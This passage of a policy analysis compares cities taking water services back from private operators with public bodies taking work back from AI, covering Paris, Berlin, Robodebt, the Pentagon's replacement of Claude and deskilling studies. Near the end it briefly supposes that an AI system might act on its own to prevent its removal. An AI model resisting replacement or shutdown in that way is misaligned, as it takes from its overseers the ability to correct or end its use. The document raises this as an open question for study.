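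A provider can also refuse to sell, although its reputation may suffer. *Water remunicipalisation in Berlin and Paris* (Bauby, Hecht and Warm, 2018) reports that after Berlin's referendum, Veolia did not want to give up a profitable share that also served as an example of part-privatisation, but staying would have damaged its image. RWE had less reason to resist, because it had large debts and needed capital. Hecht was managing the German association of public water operators when the paper appeared, so the paper's account of Veolia may not be neutral.

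Resistance can come from inside the public sector too. According to Turri, Eau de Paris at first faced several problems, including opposition from municipal employees, but overcame them within two years. In Naples, the city government adopted the campaigners' model but then rejected many of their proposals.

Most returns to public management are reversible, so opponents who lose may get another chance at a later election. People in both Paris and Naples told Turri that a new majority could change how the city runs its water. In transport, Saint-Malo moved from public to delegated management in 2014 and Beaune did the same in 2016. Thionville took its network back and later reversed the decision.

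French water services have also moved in both directions. *Contracting Back Municipal Water Services* counts more than 200 changes from private to public management between 1998 and 2014, and more than 200 the other way. *Reclaiming Public Services* states that no French city had privatised its water in twenty years. Both can be true only if "city" excludes small places. A later count found more than 390 privatisations between 2009 and 2021, affecting fewer than two million users in total, an average of about 5,000 per privatisation.

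### The case for keeping the contractor

The best argument for keeping a private contractor is that a government can get most of the benefit of ending the contract just by being able to end it. Larger French municipalities paid no more for private water than for public water, and they tended to drop companies that overcharged. If such a municipality took its water service back, it would pay for new software, legal work and staff transfers without an obvious saving. It would also lose specialists whom a large company can share among many towns, as one did with the engineers who worked on the Paris network.

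A contract also protects a service from politicians. If a private company had been running Naples's water, the city could not have made it hire 230 people without paying for them openly. A public operator has no renewal date at which rivals can offer to do the work better. The Spanish evidence that councils are more likely to take services back as elections approach is some reason to suspect that councillors do not always act in users' interest.

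This argument is strong for a large city that has several bidders and enough expert staff to supervise them. It weakens as those staff leave, which contracting out tends to cause. It is also weak where companies avoid competing, as they did in French transport. Providers would also have little reason to fear a threat that no government ever carried out.

Small municipalities have the most to gain from a better alternative, because they are the ones that overpay, but they are the least able to create one alone. Joining with neighbours may help, depending on the arrangement. Between 2009 and 2021, French water services under general-purpose associations of municipalities were more likely to return to public operation than those under a single municipality. Services under syndicates, which municipalities set up to manage one service, were less likely to.

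## Were services cheaper or better after they were taken back?

Water became cheaper in Paris, Berlin and Budapest after those cities took it back, and much more expensive in Atlanta. The change of operator only partly explains these price changes. Paris no longer had to pay business taxes or a company's profit, a cartel authority forced Berlin's prices down, and Atlanta had to rebuild its sewers. Service in the three European cities stayed about as good as before.

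KPMG compared these four cities in its 2019 review for the English water companies' association. It started from a campaigners' list of services returned to public ownership and left out places with fewer than 200,000 people or too little published information. It concluded that the evidence of any benefit was "at best mixed". The association was fighting nationalisation at the time, but several of KPMG's arguments are sound.

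### Where the savings in Paris came from

Eau de Paris saved €35 million in its first year, according to Lobina and colleagues, who wrote partly for an association of public water operators. They attribute the saving to the new operator paying no corporation tax or dividends, putting all its works out to tender, and running production and distribution as one organisation. Eau de Paris cut its price by 8% in July 2011.

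The 8% cut applied only to the operator's charge per cubic metre, which fell from €1.046 to €0.963. The fixed yearly charge did not change, so drinking water became 6.8% cheaper for a household using 120 cubic metres a year, a saving of about €10. Drinking water made up only about a third of the full bill in 2016, and the rest was for sewerage, taxes and levies.

KPMG argues that bills could have fallen for tax reasons alone, however well or badly the new operator performed. The best evidence comes from the regional audit chamber, which calculates in *L'alimentation en eau potable à Paris* (Chambre régionale des comptes, 2017) that a public operator's exemption from two business taxes saves Paris €15 million to €16 million a year, or about €0.10 per cubic metre. That more than covered the price cut of €0.08 per cubic metre. Customers did pay less, but the tax authorities lost what the exemption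 saved, so this part of the saving is not a gain in efficiency.

Much of the rest of the saving probably came from no longer paying the company's profit. The auditors found that in 2014 the company's fee and unexplained head-office charges cost customers €0.10 per cubic metre at one neighbouring service and €0.21 at another. At the lower rate, Paris would have paid €17 million a year on its 170 million cubic metres. Adding the tax gives €32 million to €33 million, close to the €35 million claimed. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different years and services, but it suggests that the claimed saving is plausible and that little of it need have come from better management.

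KPMG also calls the price cut politically motivated, and politicians did have a large say in it. The city's contract with Eau de Paris capped the price, and before the takeover the city's economic comparison had not clearly favoured full public operation over the two part-private options the city had shortlisted. But Eau de Paris could afford the cut. In 2015 it still took in €36 million more than its running costs, and it had reduced its debt from €77 million in 2011 to €66 million.

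Eau de Paris's costs rose quickly, however. Excluding levies it collected for other bodies, they increased by 29.5%, from €142 million in 2010 to €184 million in 2015. Depreciation accounted for nearly a third of the increase. The companies had already written off most of the assets they handed over, so Eau de Paris had little depreciation to charge until it made its own investments. Staff costs rose by 20%, partly because it aligned the pay of employees from several organisations and hired more support staff. Savings calculated from the first year therefore reflect unusually low costs.

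The auditors put the cost of the transition at almost €30 million, less than the saving claimed for one year. They were more critical of the city, which charged the water service more than €13 million a year in fees they considered abnormally high. The city set one of these fees, for the space the pipes occupied, just before new national limits took effect, and from 2010 to 2014 it was 80 times the new maximum. Through these fees, water customers paid almost as much into the city's general budget as the tax exemption saved them.

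### Paris and its neighbours

The city's announcements about the audits left out most of the criticism. Eau de Paris' press release *La Chambre régionale des comptes rend un rapport très favorable* (2014) welcomed the first audit of the new operator and reported that it had exceeded its targets on almost every indicator. A second audit that year covered the city's water policy, and the city's release again reported praise. The Chambre régionale des comptes noted that by 2017 the city had not carried out the recommendations in that second audit, which included publishing accounts that showed customers the full cost of their drinking water.

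After the next round of audits, Ville de Paris' *La chambre régionale des comptes confirme la pertinence et la résilience* (2017) quoted the auditors as finding that the operator had "successfully" taken over the service, with an ellipsis after the word. In the audit of the city's water budget, which is from the same series and shares much of the same text, the next words are "but not without difficulties". The release also noted that Paris still had the cheapest water of the services examined, but did not mention how far the others had caught up.

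The auditors compared Paris with two neighbouring groups of suburbs that had kept private operators. Sedif, the larger, uses Veolia, and the Gennevilliers group uses Suez. The prices below are for a cubic metre of drinking water on 1 January, before taxes and levies.

| Year | Paris | Sedif (Veolia) | Gennevilliers (Suez) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €1.225 | €1.734 | €1.628 |
| 2014 | €1.175 | €1.476 | €1.735 |
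| 2017 | €1.193 | €1.370 | €1.324 |
| Change, 2010–2017 | −2.6% | −21.0% | −18.7% |

Paris is cheaper to supply with water because half of its water comes from relatively clean underground sources and flows to the city by gravity. Its pipes are also short for the number of people they supply, and most run through sewers and tunnels that workers can walk into. A low price is therefore weak evidence for public operation. The change in price between 2010 and 2017 is a better test because the city had the same advantages in both years.

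Paris did worse than both neighbours on that test, as KPMG points out. But the neighbours had more room to cut, since Sedif's price had been 41% higher than that of Paris and Gennevilliers' 33% higher. Gennevilliers' price was also due to rise to €1.46 in 2018, when the supplier began softening the water, leaving it only about 10% below the 2010 level.

The neighbours both signed new contracts after the takeover, and may also have got better terms because Paris had left. The French competition and consumer authority, quoted by the Chambre régionale des comptes, examined about fifty water contracts that came up for renewal in this period. The existing company won about 85% of them and national rivals often didn't bid, yet prices fell by around 26% for the same service. The authority attributed the fall to councils' threats to run the service themselves.

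Eaufrance (2018), the French public information service on water, reports a similar pattern for contracts renewed in 2014. The companies' share of the price fell by 18% for drinking water and 27% for sewerage, and 47% of the services had studied a return to public operation. These cuts are much larger than the 3% average that Mayol and Saussier found. Eaufrance gives more weight to services that sell more water, so the most likely explanation is that large services got big reductions while most small ones got very little.

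If Paris helped its neighbours bargain, comparing it with them understates the effect of its decision, because people outside the city benefited too. Nobody has measured how large that outside benefit was. Paris does better when compared with the national average. French drinking-water prices rose by an average of about 1% a year between 2009 and 2011, the period in which Paris cut its price, according to the Cour des comptes' *Rapport public annuel 2015* (2015).

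### Had the companies already improved the service?

KPMG argues that the companies had already made the large improvements in Paris by 2009, and most of the evidence supports this. Between 1985 and 2009 the companies renewed or repaired 1,100 kilometres of pipe, more than half the network, and leakage fell from 22% to 3.5%. Blue Community's *Eau de Paris* (2025), which presents the operator's own view, calls the same period one of "chronic underinvestment". The companies may well have spent less on pipes than they collected for that purpose, as auditors complained at the time, but they did not leave the network in a bad state.

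Customers paid heavily for the improvement. Lobina and colleagues report that the pre-tax price of water rose by 174% over the leases, which they give as 6.95% a year by dividing the total by 25. The compound rate is a little over 4% a year, close to the 4.5% in a Suez document that KPMG cites, so the two sides agree on the size of the increase but not on whether it was justified. In 2002 a consultancy set up by associations of mayors and local authorities found prices 25% to 30% above what costs warranted. If that was still true in 2009, the 8% cut removed only about a third of the excess.

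KPMG adds that service stopped improving at its earlier rate after 2010. This is true but not a fair criticism, because a city that has already cut leakage so far can't cut it by that much again. The later rise in leakage is more worrying. Lobina and colleagues put leakage at around 8% from 2010 to 2013 and around 10% from 2015 to 2018, and attribute the change mainly to ageing meters and to a pause in leak detection after asbestos was discovered in the pipes in 2014. Since taking over, Eau de Paris has counted leaks more strictly than the companies did, so 2010 is hard to compare with 2009, but the later rise happened entirely under public operation. Even so, 10% was about half the French average.

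Other measures are harder to interpret. In 2014, 91.5% of the water put into the Paris network reached its users, a higher share than in either neighbour's network. Yet Paris lost 22.6 cubic metres a day for each kilometre of pipe, about twice as much as its neighbours. Both can be true because each kilometre of pipe carries far more water in Paris than in the suburbs. Paris also had 0.7 written complaints per thousand customers, against 5.7 at Sedif, but its customers are mostly landlords and managers of whole buildings, who have less reason to write in.

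By KPMG's count, Eau de Paris missed 15 of 38 performance targets, ten of them by more than 10%. The water itself passed at least 99.6% of its bacterial and chemical tests every year from 2011 to 2014, even though KPMG describes the targets as measures of drinking-water quality.

KPMG's main concern about the future was that Paris was replacing its pipes too slowly, at about 0.4% a year, a rate at which the whole network would take 250 years to replace. The concern was reasonable given figures that ended in 2014, though a city that had just renewed half its network could reasonably slow down for a while. Lobina and colleagues report that the rate had reached 0.85% by 2018, which implies about 118 years. From 2015 to 2018 the operator invested an average of €77 million a year, and it could have repaid all its debt from less than a year's surplus. Late in 2014 its own managers had feared debts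 of more than €200 million by 2020 if water use kept falling, costs rose by 2% a year and the formula for adjusting prices didn't change.

Paris also did more for people who cannot pay their water bills, a gain that prices and leakage don't reflect. The two companies had together given €175,000 a year to a fund that helps these people. Eau de Paris raised this to €500,000 and does not cut anyone off for non-payment, even in squats. The earlier private contracts could have required the same but did not.

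### Berlin after the purchase

Berlin's drinking water became cheaper because of the cartel office's order, which came before the city had bought back any shares. KPMG is right that public ownership did not cause the fall in price, but it goes too far in calling the two "completely unrelated". The water company agreed to extend the price cuts only after Veolia had sold its shares, and private shareholders would have had more reason to keep fighting the cuts.

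KPMG also defends the earlier, part-private period. It reports that Berlin's water prices rose 64% between 1992 and 1999, before the sale (about 7.4% a year), and 22% between 1999 and 2007 (about 2.5% a year). Elsewhere the review gives the earlier rise as about 150%, so the exact comparison is uncertain. In both periods prices rose faster in Berlin than in Germany as a whole. Yet in 2008 a three-person household in Berlin paid €311 a year for drinking water, slightly less than the average of €327 in large German cities. The cartel office reached a harsher verdict because it compared Berlin with only three other cities.

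Investment fell after the purchases. KPMG estimates that the company invested 14% less a year in 2012–2016 than in 1999–2008, before adjusting for inflation. KPMG combined two sets of data that may not match, and Veolia still held its shares for almost two of the five later years. The earlier period also included work to bring East Berlin's network up to standard. The estimate still fits other evidence, since the company was cutting staff at the time and had to service the loan for the shares.

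Berlin's water service hardly changed after the city took it back. In 2018 quality was still high and leakage was 3%, below the German average. The city kept the whole management team, including the chief executive whom the private owners had brought in, so Berlin is a poor test of whether public managers run water better than private ones.

### Atlanta and Budapest

Atlanta is KPMG's clearest example of a service that got worse. In 1999 the city gave United Water, a Suez subsidiary, a 20-year contract to run its water system, and the two sides ended it in 2003. The average monthly bill for water and sewerage then rose from $49.60 in 2003 to $107.54 in 2009. KPMG's chart reaches $151.92 in 2012, but it comes from a review KPMG wrote for the city in April 2009, so the figures for 2010 to 2012 must be forecasts.

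Most of the increase probably had little to do with who ran the water system. Before the contract began, Atlanta had made legally binding agreements with the federal authorities to stop untreated sewage flowing into the Chattahoochee River. It spent nearly $2 billion on sewer repairs after 2003, and customers would have paid for these under any operator. City auditors suggested that the sewer work may have taken money from the water pipes. The system lost 6.9 billion gallons of water in 2013 and 8.1 billion in 2015, and in 2017 the city had still not adopted the leak-detection plan its consultant recommended three years earlier. That was the city's failure, but without a loss figure for 2003 it is impossible to say whether the company had lost less water.

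The company had also fallen short, saving $29.4 million in three years instead of the $52.9 million it had promised, partly because the city had begun cutting costs before the contract started. It also took on a network in worse condition than the city had disclosed. The contract was based on 1,171 water meters a year needing repair, but 11,108 broke in the first year, according to the American water companies' association. Neither side could make the contract work, and the city still had the same old network afterwards.

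Budapest had a more successful partnership. In 1997 Suez and RWE bought about a quarter of the city's waterworks and paid $91 million for the right to manage it for 25 years. The workforce shrank by about 40%, and water lost or not billed fell from 22.5% of the total to less than 17%. Prices rose, partly because the city had valued the assets highly to raise more from the sale.

The city bought the companies out in 2012, ten years early. The waterworks' managers explain in a paper that the investors had little left to contribute after fifteen years, but had calculated their return over the full twenty-five. Prices then fell slightly and stayed fixed for three years, while leakage remained about the same. The city seems to have kept the improvements that the companies had helped to make. Staff numbers began to rise again, though the waterworks was also serving a larger area.

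### Why the places that leave are a poor sample

All these before-and-after comparisons have what researchers call a selection problem, because towns with bad contracts are more likely to take a service back. This can make public operation look either better or worse than it is.

A service can look better after it is taken back because some bad results are temporary. Suppose a hundred towns pay their water companies an average of €2.00 per cubic metre, and the ten most expensive pay €2.40. Half of the extra €0.40 has lasting causes, such as hilly ground, and the other half comes from a run of burst pipes that will end by itself. Within a few years, the price in those ten towns will fall by 8% to €2.20, whether or not they take their water back.

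The problem works the other way when a contract fails because the service itself is in trouble, since the new operator inherits the old pipes and the deferred repairs. Atlanta is one example, and Hamilton in Canada may be another. Hamilton's contract limited the company's responsibility for maintenance to $10,000 a year, and many people suspected that the company put off repairs until they cost more than that. The city took its plants back in 2004. The utility's workforce grew from 182 to 302 by 2017, and its rates rose by 2.7% a year more than inflation between 2008 and 2017. Those figures could mean that the public operator was inefficient or was doing work the company had avoided.

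The larger French municipalities that Chong and colleagues studied tended to drop water companies that overcharged. This selection removes some of the worst contracts from the private group and makes the remaining ones look better. It may be one reason private water cost significantly more only in the smaller municipalities, where overcharging did not make a company more likely to lose its contract.

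The study adjusts for differences in local conditions, so it is stronger evidence on prices than the experience of any of the four cities. But it compares towns with public and private operators, and a small town that switches will not necessarily get the lower price. The town would first have to pay for the move, and it may lack the engineers and software that established public operators already have.

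A better test would match each town that left with one that had a similar price, network and contract but renewed, then follow both for several years. Even that would miss part of the effect if companies lowered prices in the towns that stayed because a neighbouring town had just left.

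## What would be the same and what different in taking a function back from AI?

A public body that wants to take a function back from AI can return the work to people or switch to another supplier's AI, and these are very different tasks. In 2026 the United States military replaced Anthropic's AI models with competitors' models in about seven months. The cases in which organisations went back to people are smaller, and people who could do the work were still easy to find. None of these cases resembles Paris, where companies had run the water service for 25 years before the city took it back.

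### Australia's automated welfare debts

In 2016 Australia's welfare agency began using an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The averages were wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money.

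Before Robodebt, staff had often asked employers for payroll records. The scheme left recipients to prove they owed nothing, which allowed the agency to increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Undoing the harm took much longer. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

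Staff only partly replaced the system. They again needed evidence such as payslips before claiming a debt. But since December 2020 the agency has also received employers' payroll reports, which show what people earned in each pay period. That should prevent many of the discrepancies Robodebt was designed to find, so the agency did not need enough staff to make 20,000 checks a week by hand.

The Dutch government could more easily stop using SyRI, a system that combined several agencies' data to identify possible benefit fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal. SyRI had only flagged people for investigation, so the investigators were still in their jobs when the government stopped using it.

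### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the American military's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted it for all lawful purposes. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but also gave them six months to phase it out, according to Futurism's *Killer Claude*. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk". On 6 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most. (This detail comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a court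 opinion.)

Officials had known that leaving would take preparation. Two weeks before the ban, one told Axios that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Changing everything attached to the model took longer. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March that Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude. Any replacement also needed security approval. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products that the military was using in its operations in Iran (Bloomberg's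 *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). The military reportedly kept using Claude in those operations after the ban (Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026)).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department therefore narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline of 2 September. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude, with no effect on operations. The replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with some that anyone can download and run, such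 as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells the platform, so both had reason to describe the change as painless. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official, speaking anonymously, complained to Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. But the official blamed the way the department had installed its AI, which could not read email or run agents, so the complaint is weak evidence about which model was better.

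Claude was probably easier for the Pentagon to replace because its analysts had continued to do the work, so it did not have to find new ones. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons.

The wider ban was less successful than the Pentagon's own decision. Agencies across the government had begun to stop using Anthropic's products, but on 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban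 Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company by two votes to one, in a separate case under a different law (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). If the Pentagon had simply declined to renew its contracts with Anthropic, it would probably have avoided most of this litigation.

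### Firms that went back to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it left most of the work with the assistant, which it estimated later that year was doing the work of 853 agents.

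In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank workers' union took the matter to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing. In August, before the staff had left, the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees stay.

Both firms had an easy starting point because many other companies still employ people in customer service, and a new hire can learn the job fairly quickly. A tax inspector or a child-protection worker takes much longer to train, and a government may be the only employer that trains them.

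### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

People who keep their jobs may still get worse at the work if AI does part of it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where some clinics use AI to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. A Polish study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

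HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or much larger than six points. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

An important weakness of the study is that something besides the use of AI may have changed between the two periods it compares. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients, for example, could also lower detection. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

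Newer studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
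| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' loss might therefore be temporary.

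But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That group was also still learning during the trial, which lasted more than three years, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, nevertheless called it a reassuring signal.

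All of these doctors were still performing colonoscopies themselves, with or without a marker on the screen, so the studies are more relevant to a public body whose staff work alongside AI than to one that has handed over the whole task. Caseworkers who have not decided a claim for eight years could lose much more skill, and many of them would have left by then.

### What would probably be the same

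There is too little direct evidence to compare AI with contracted services case by case, so the rest of this comparison is mostly inference.

A public body would probably depend on an AI supplier's systems and data much as it depends on those of a private operator. Paris could not send out water bills without its former water companies' software, and the Pentagon could not remove Claude from Maven without rebuilding the workflows that depended on it. Users also learn a model's weaknesses by working with it. Kahn told Scientific American that people might go on checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A contract can require a supplier to hand over prompts, records and settings, but users would still have to learn the new model's weaknesses.

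The choice of suppliers would also be limited, though the Pentagon had more choice than Paris. Michael said it was a mistake for the department to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected little disruption from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single supplier. But having several suppliers may not resolve a dispute about terms. OpenAI signed an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

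A believable threat to leave brought the Paris water companies to serious talks, but it may be less useful in such disputes. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though the Pentagon had alternatives and showed that it was willing to use them. The company was defending limits on how the military could use its product, and the threat of lost revenue is more likely to make a supplier lower its price than drop limits like these.

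End dates should be as valuable when delegating to AI as they were for water contracts, and for the same reasons. The Pentagon had to set its own deadline during a dispute and a war.

European Union law now gives customers some of the help that Paris lacked. The Data Act's rules on switching between cloud services, which have applied since 12 September 2025, probably cover most AI models that a public body uses over the internet. A customer who wants to leave has to give no more than two months' notice. The provider then has 30 days to help move the data and other digital assets while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. After that, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

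Paris had to pay its old companies for transitional services, so these rights could be valuable. They also apply when a customer moves the work to its own computers. But the customer cannot take the provider's trade secrets, which would normally include the model. Several of the duties also do not apply to services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer, and a public body is especially likely to have bought such a service for an unusual function. The Act also does not supply people who can do the work.

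### What would be harder

The greatest difficulty in returning work to people would be that an AI supplier has no staff who have done that work. Paris and HMRC both recovered skills by taking on their providers' staff, but hiring an AI supplier's engineers would help very little, because they know how the model works but have never decided a benefit claim or inspected a restaurant.

The volume of work could be another obstacle. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. That is a drop from about 4,000 working hours to four. Sankar was promoting the product, and the figure may leave out the time people spend checking the results. If it is even roughly right, returning the work to people would force the military to plan far fewer strikes or accept much slower planning.

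There is better evidence for a medical example. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms had 44% less reading to do than those working in the usual way, with two readers for each image. If a screening programme had cut its staff to match, going back to the usual way would take about 79% more reading time than its remaining staff could provide.

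Going back might also make the service worse. The Swedish radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In another trial in the same review, doctors diagnosing prepared written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though real patients may be harder for a model to diagnose. The review also describes an AI system for detecting sepsis that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, and Robodebt was plainly worse than the checks it replaced. A public body would have to measure its own system to know whether going back would make the service better or worse.

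Taking a function back from AI would be harder to defend politically if the AI did the work better than its replacement. Supporters of public water could promise residents a service at least as good as before. A health minister who withdrew a more accurate AI system would have to defend an increase in missed cancers, even if there were good reasons not to depend on the supplier.

An AI supplier can also withdraw or change its service much faster than a water company can. The appeals court in Washington took seriously the Pentagon's fear that a restricted model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Governments can interrupt the service too. According to FedScoop, the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's newest models through export controls in June 2026, then lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A public body that relied on such a model could lose it because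 of another country's decision. The government would then have to take the work back without notice, whereas the governments in earlier sections chose when to end a delegation.

### What would be easier

A public body leaving an AI supplier would usually have no pipes or meters to buy, and would usually not face the kind of claim to decades of future income that Berlin and Chicago faced. A supplier could have such a claim if a government signed a very long contract with guaranteed payments, but the technology does not require such a contract. The department's replacement models ran through Palantir's existing platform, and a government can also run some AI, such as the Nemotron models, on its own computers.

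Running the old and new systems in parallel should also be easier with AI. A city can't build a second water network to test a new operator, but an agency can give the same cases to two AI systems, or to an AI system and a team of people, and compare the answers. It can then move the work over gradually, starting with the cases where the two agree. The old system can keep running in the meantime if it is lawful and safe enough.

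An AI system could also leave better records than Paris received from its water companies. An agency can store every case the system decides, along with the information it used. Those records would make good training material, although the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be the real ones.

AI might then help to rebuild the skills it had displaced. It could explain rules to new caseworkers, set practice cases and check their first decisions. In the Norwegian trial, however, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI but showed no significant improvement once they worked without it. That system only marked the screen and offered no teaching, so a tool built for training might do better. An agency that used one would still have to test its new staff without AI.

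### An agency with 1,000 caseworkers

The number of people matters as much as their skill. For example, a hypothetical agency has 1,000 caseworkers when it introduces AI. It dismisses nobody but stops hiring, and 10% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year. After eight years, about 430 are left (1,000 × 0.9⁸).

The agency then decides to return the work to people and can train 200 a year. It needs almost three years to replace the other 570, even if nobody else leaves. If people keep leaving at the old rate, it needs more than four years, because it also has to replace those who leave during the rebuilding. The table shows how the rebuilding time depends on when the agency changes its mind.

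| Years without hiring | Caseworkers left | Years to return to 1,000 if nobody leaves | Years if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 656 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 430 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 282 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

An agency's ability to rebuild its staff depends heavily on how many people it can train. If it trained only 100 caseworkers a year, it would never get back to 1,000, because 100 would be leaving each year as it neared that number. But 200 a year could be too many for the remaining staff to teach. After eight years of using the AI, there would be about one trainee for every two experienced caseworkers, and some of those caseworkers might have spent that time supervising the AI without deciding cases themselves.

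By the time the agency had 1,000 staff again, only about 270 of them would have worked there before the AI arrived. The British probation service had a similar problem with its new recruits.

How bad this would be depends on whether the AI can keep running. If it can, the agency can move cases to its staff as they become ready. If a court orders the AI to stop at once, as could happen with a system like Robodebt, the agency would build up a backlog of about 1,100 person-years of work before it was fully staffed, more than the original workforce did in a year. The agency might also decide that it no longer needs 1,000 people. If 600 caseworkers could do the work with another supplier's AI as an assistant, the agency would be ready in just over a year.

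The example does not allow for real agencies raising pay, bringing back retired staff or borrowing people from elsewhere, or for workloads changing over eight years. It also assumes that staff leave at a steady rate, though they may leave faster if they think AI is about to replace them.

### Is the comparison too weak to guide policy?

A sceptic could argue that water and rail contracts tell us little about AI. Taking those services back was slow and expensive mostly because the networks could not be moved, the contracts lasted decades and investors had paid for future profits. None of these obstacles is inherent to AI. The Pentagon had depended on one model for its classified work, yet it replaced nearly all use of that model in about the time Paris needed to agree its transitional contracts.

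AI also changes much faster than waterworks do. A city that took back its pipes after 25 years still needed engineers who understood pipes. An agency that wants to leave an AI system after eight years may be able to switch to a better and cheaper one, and would then have no reason to rebuild its old workforce. On this view, preserving human skills would be an expensive way to prepare for a return to human staff that rarely happens.

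The water companies bargained hard and withheld information, but they left when their contracts ended. Another weakness of the comparison is that it assumes an AI system would likewise not act on its own to prevent its removal. Experience with contractors cannot show whether that is true.

The sceptic is right that nobody should use Berlin's €1.2 billion or Boulder's ten years to estimate the money or time needed to leave an AI supplier. For a change of supplier, the Pentagon's experience is already a better guide than any water company's, even though most of the information about how well it went comes from people with an interest in it.

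The argument is much weaker where a government might have to return work to people. A court can ban automated decisions altogether, and voters or a new government might do the same. A better model would not help then. The invented agency is short of caseworkers because people leave and it doesn't replace them, not because of pipes or investors. Paris lost its own expertise in water in much the same way.
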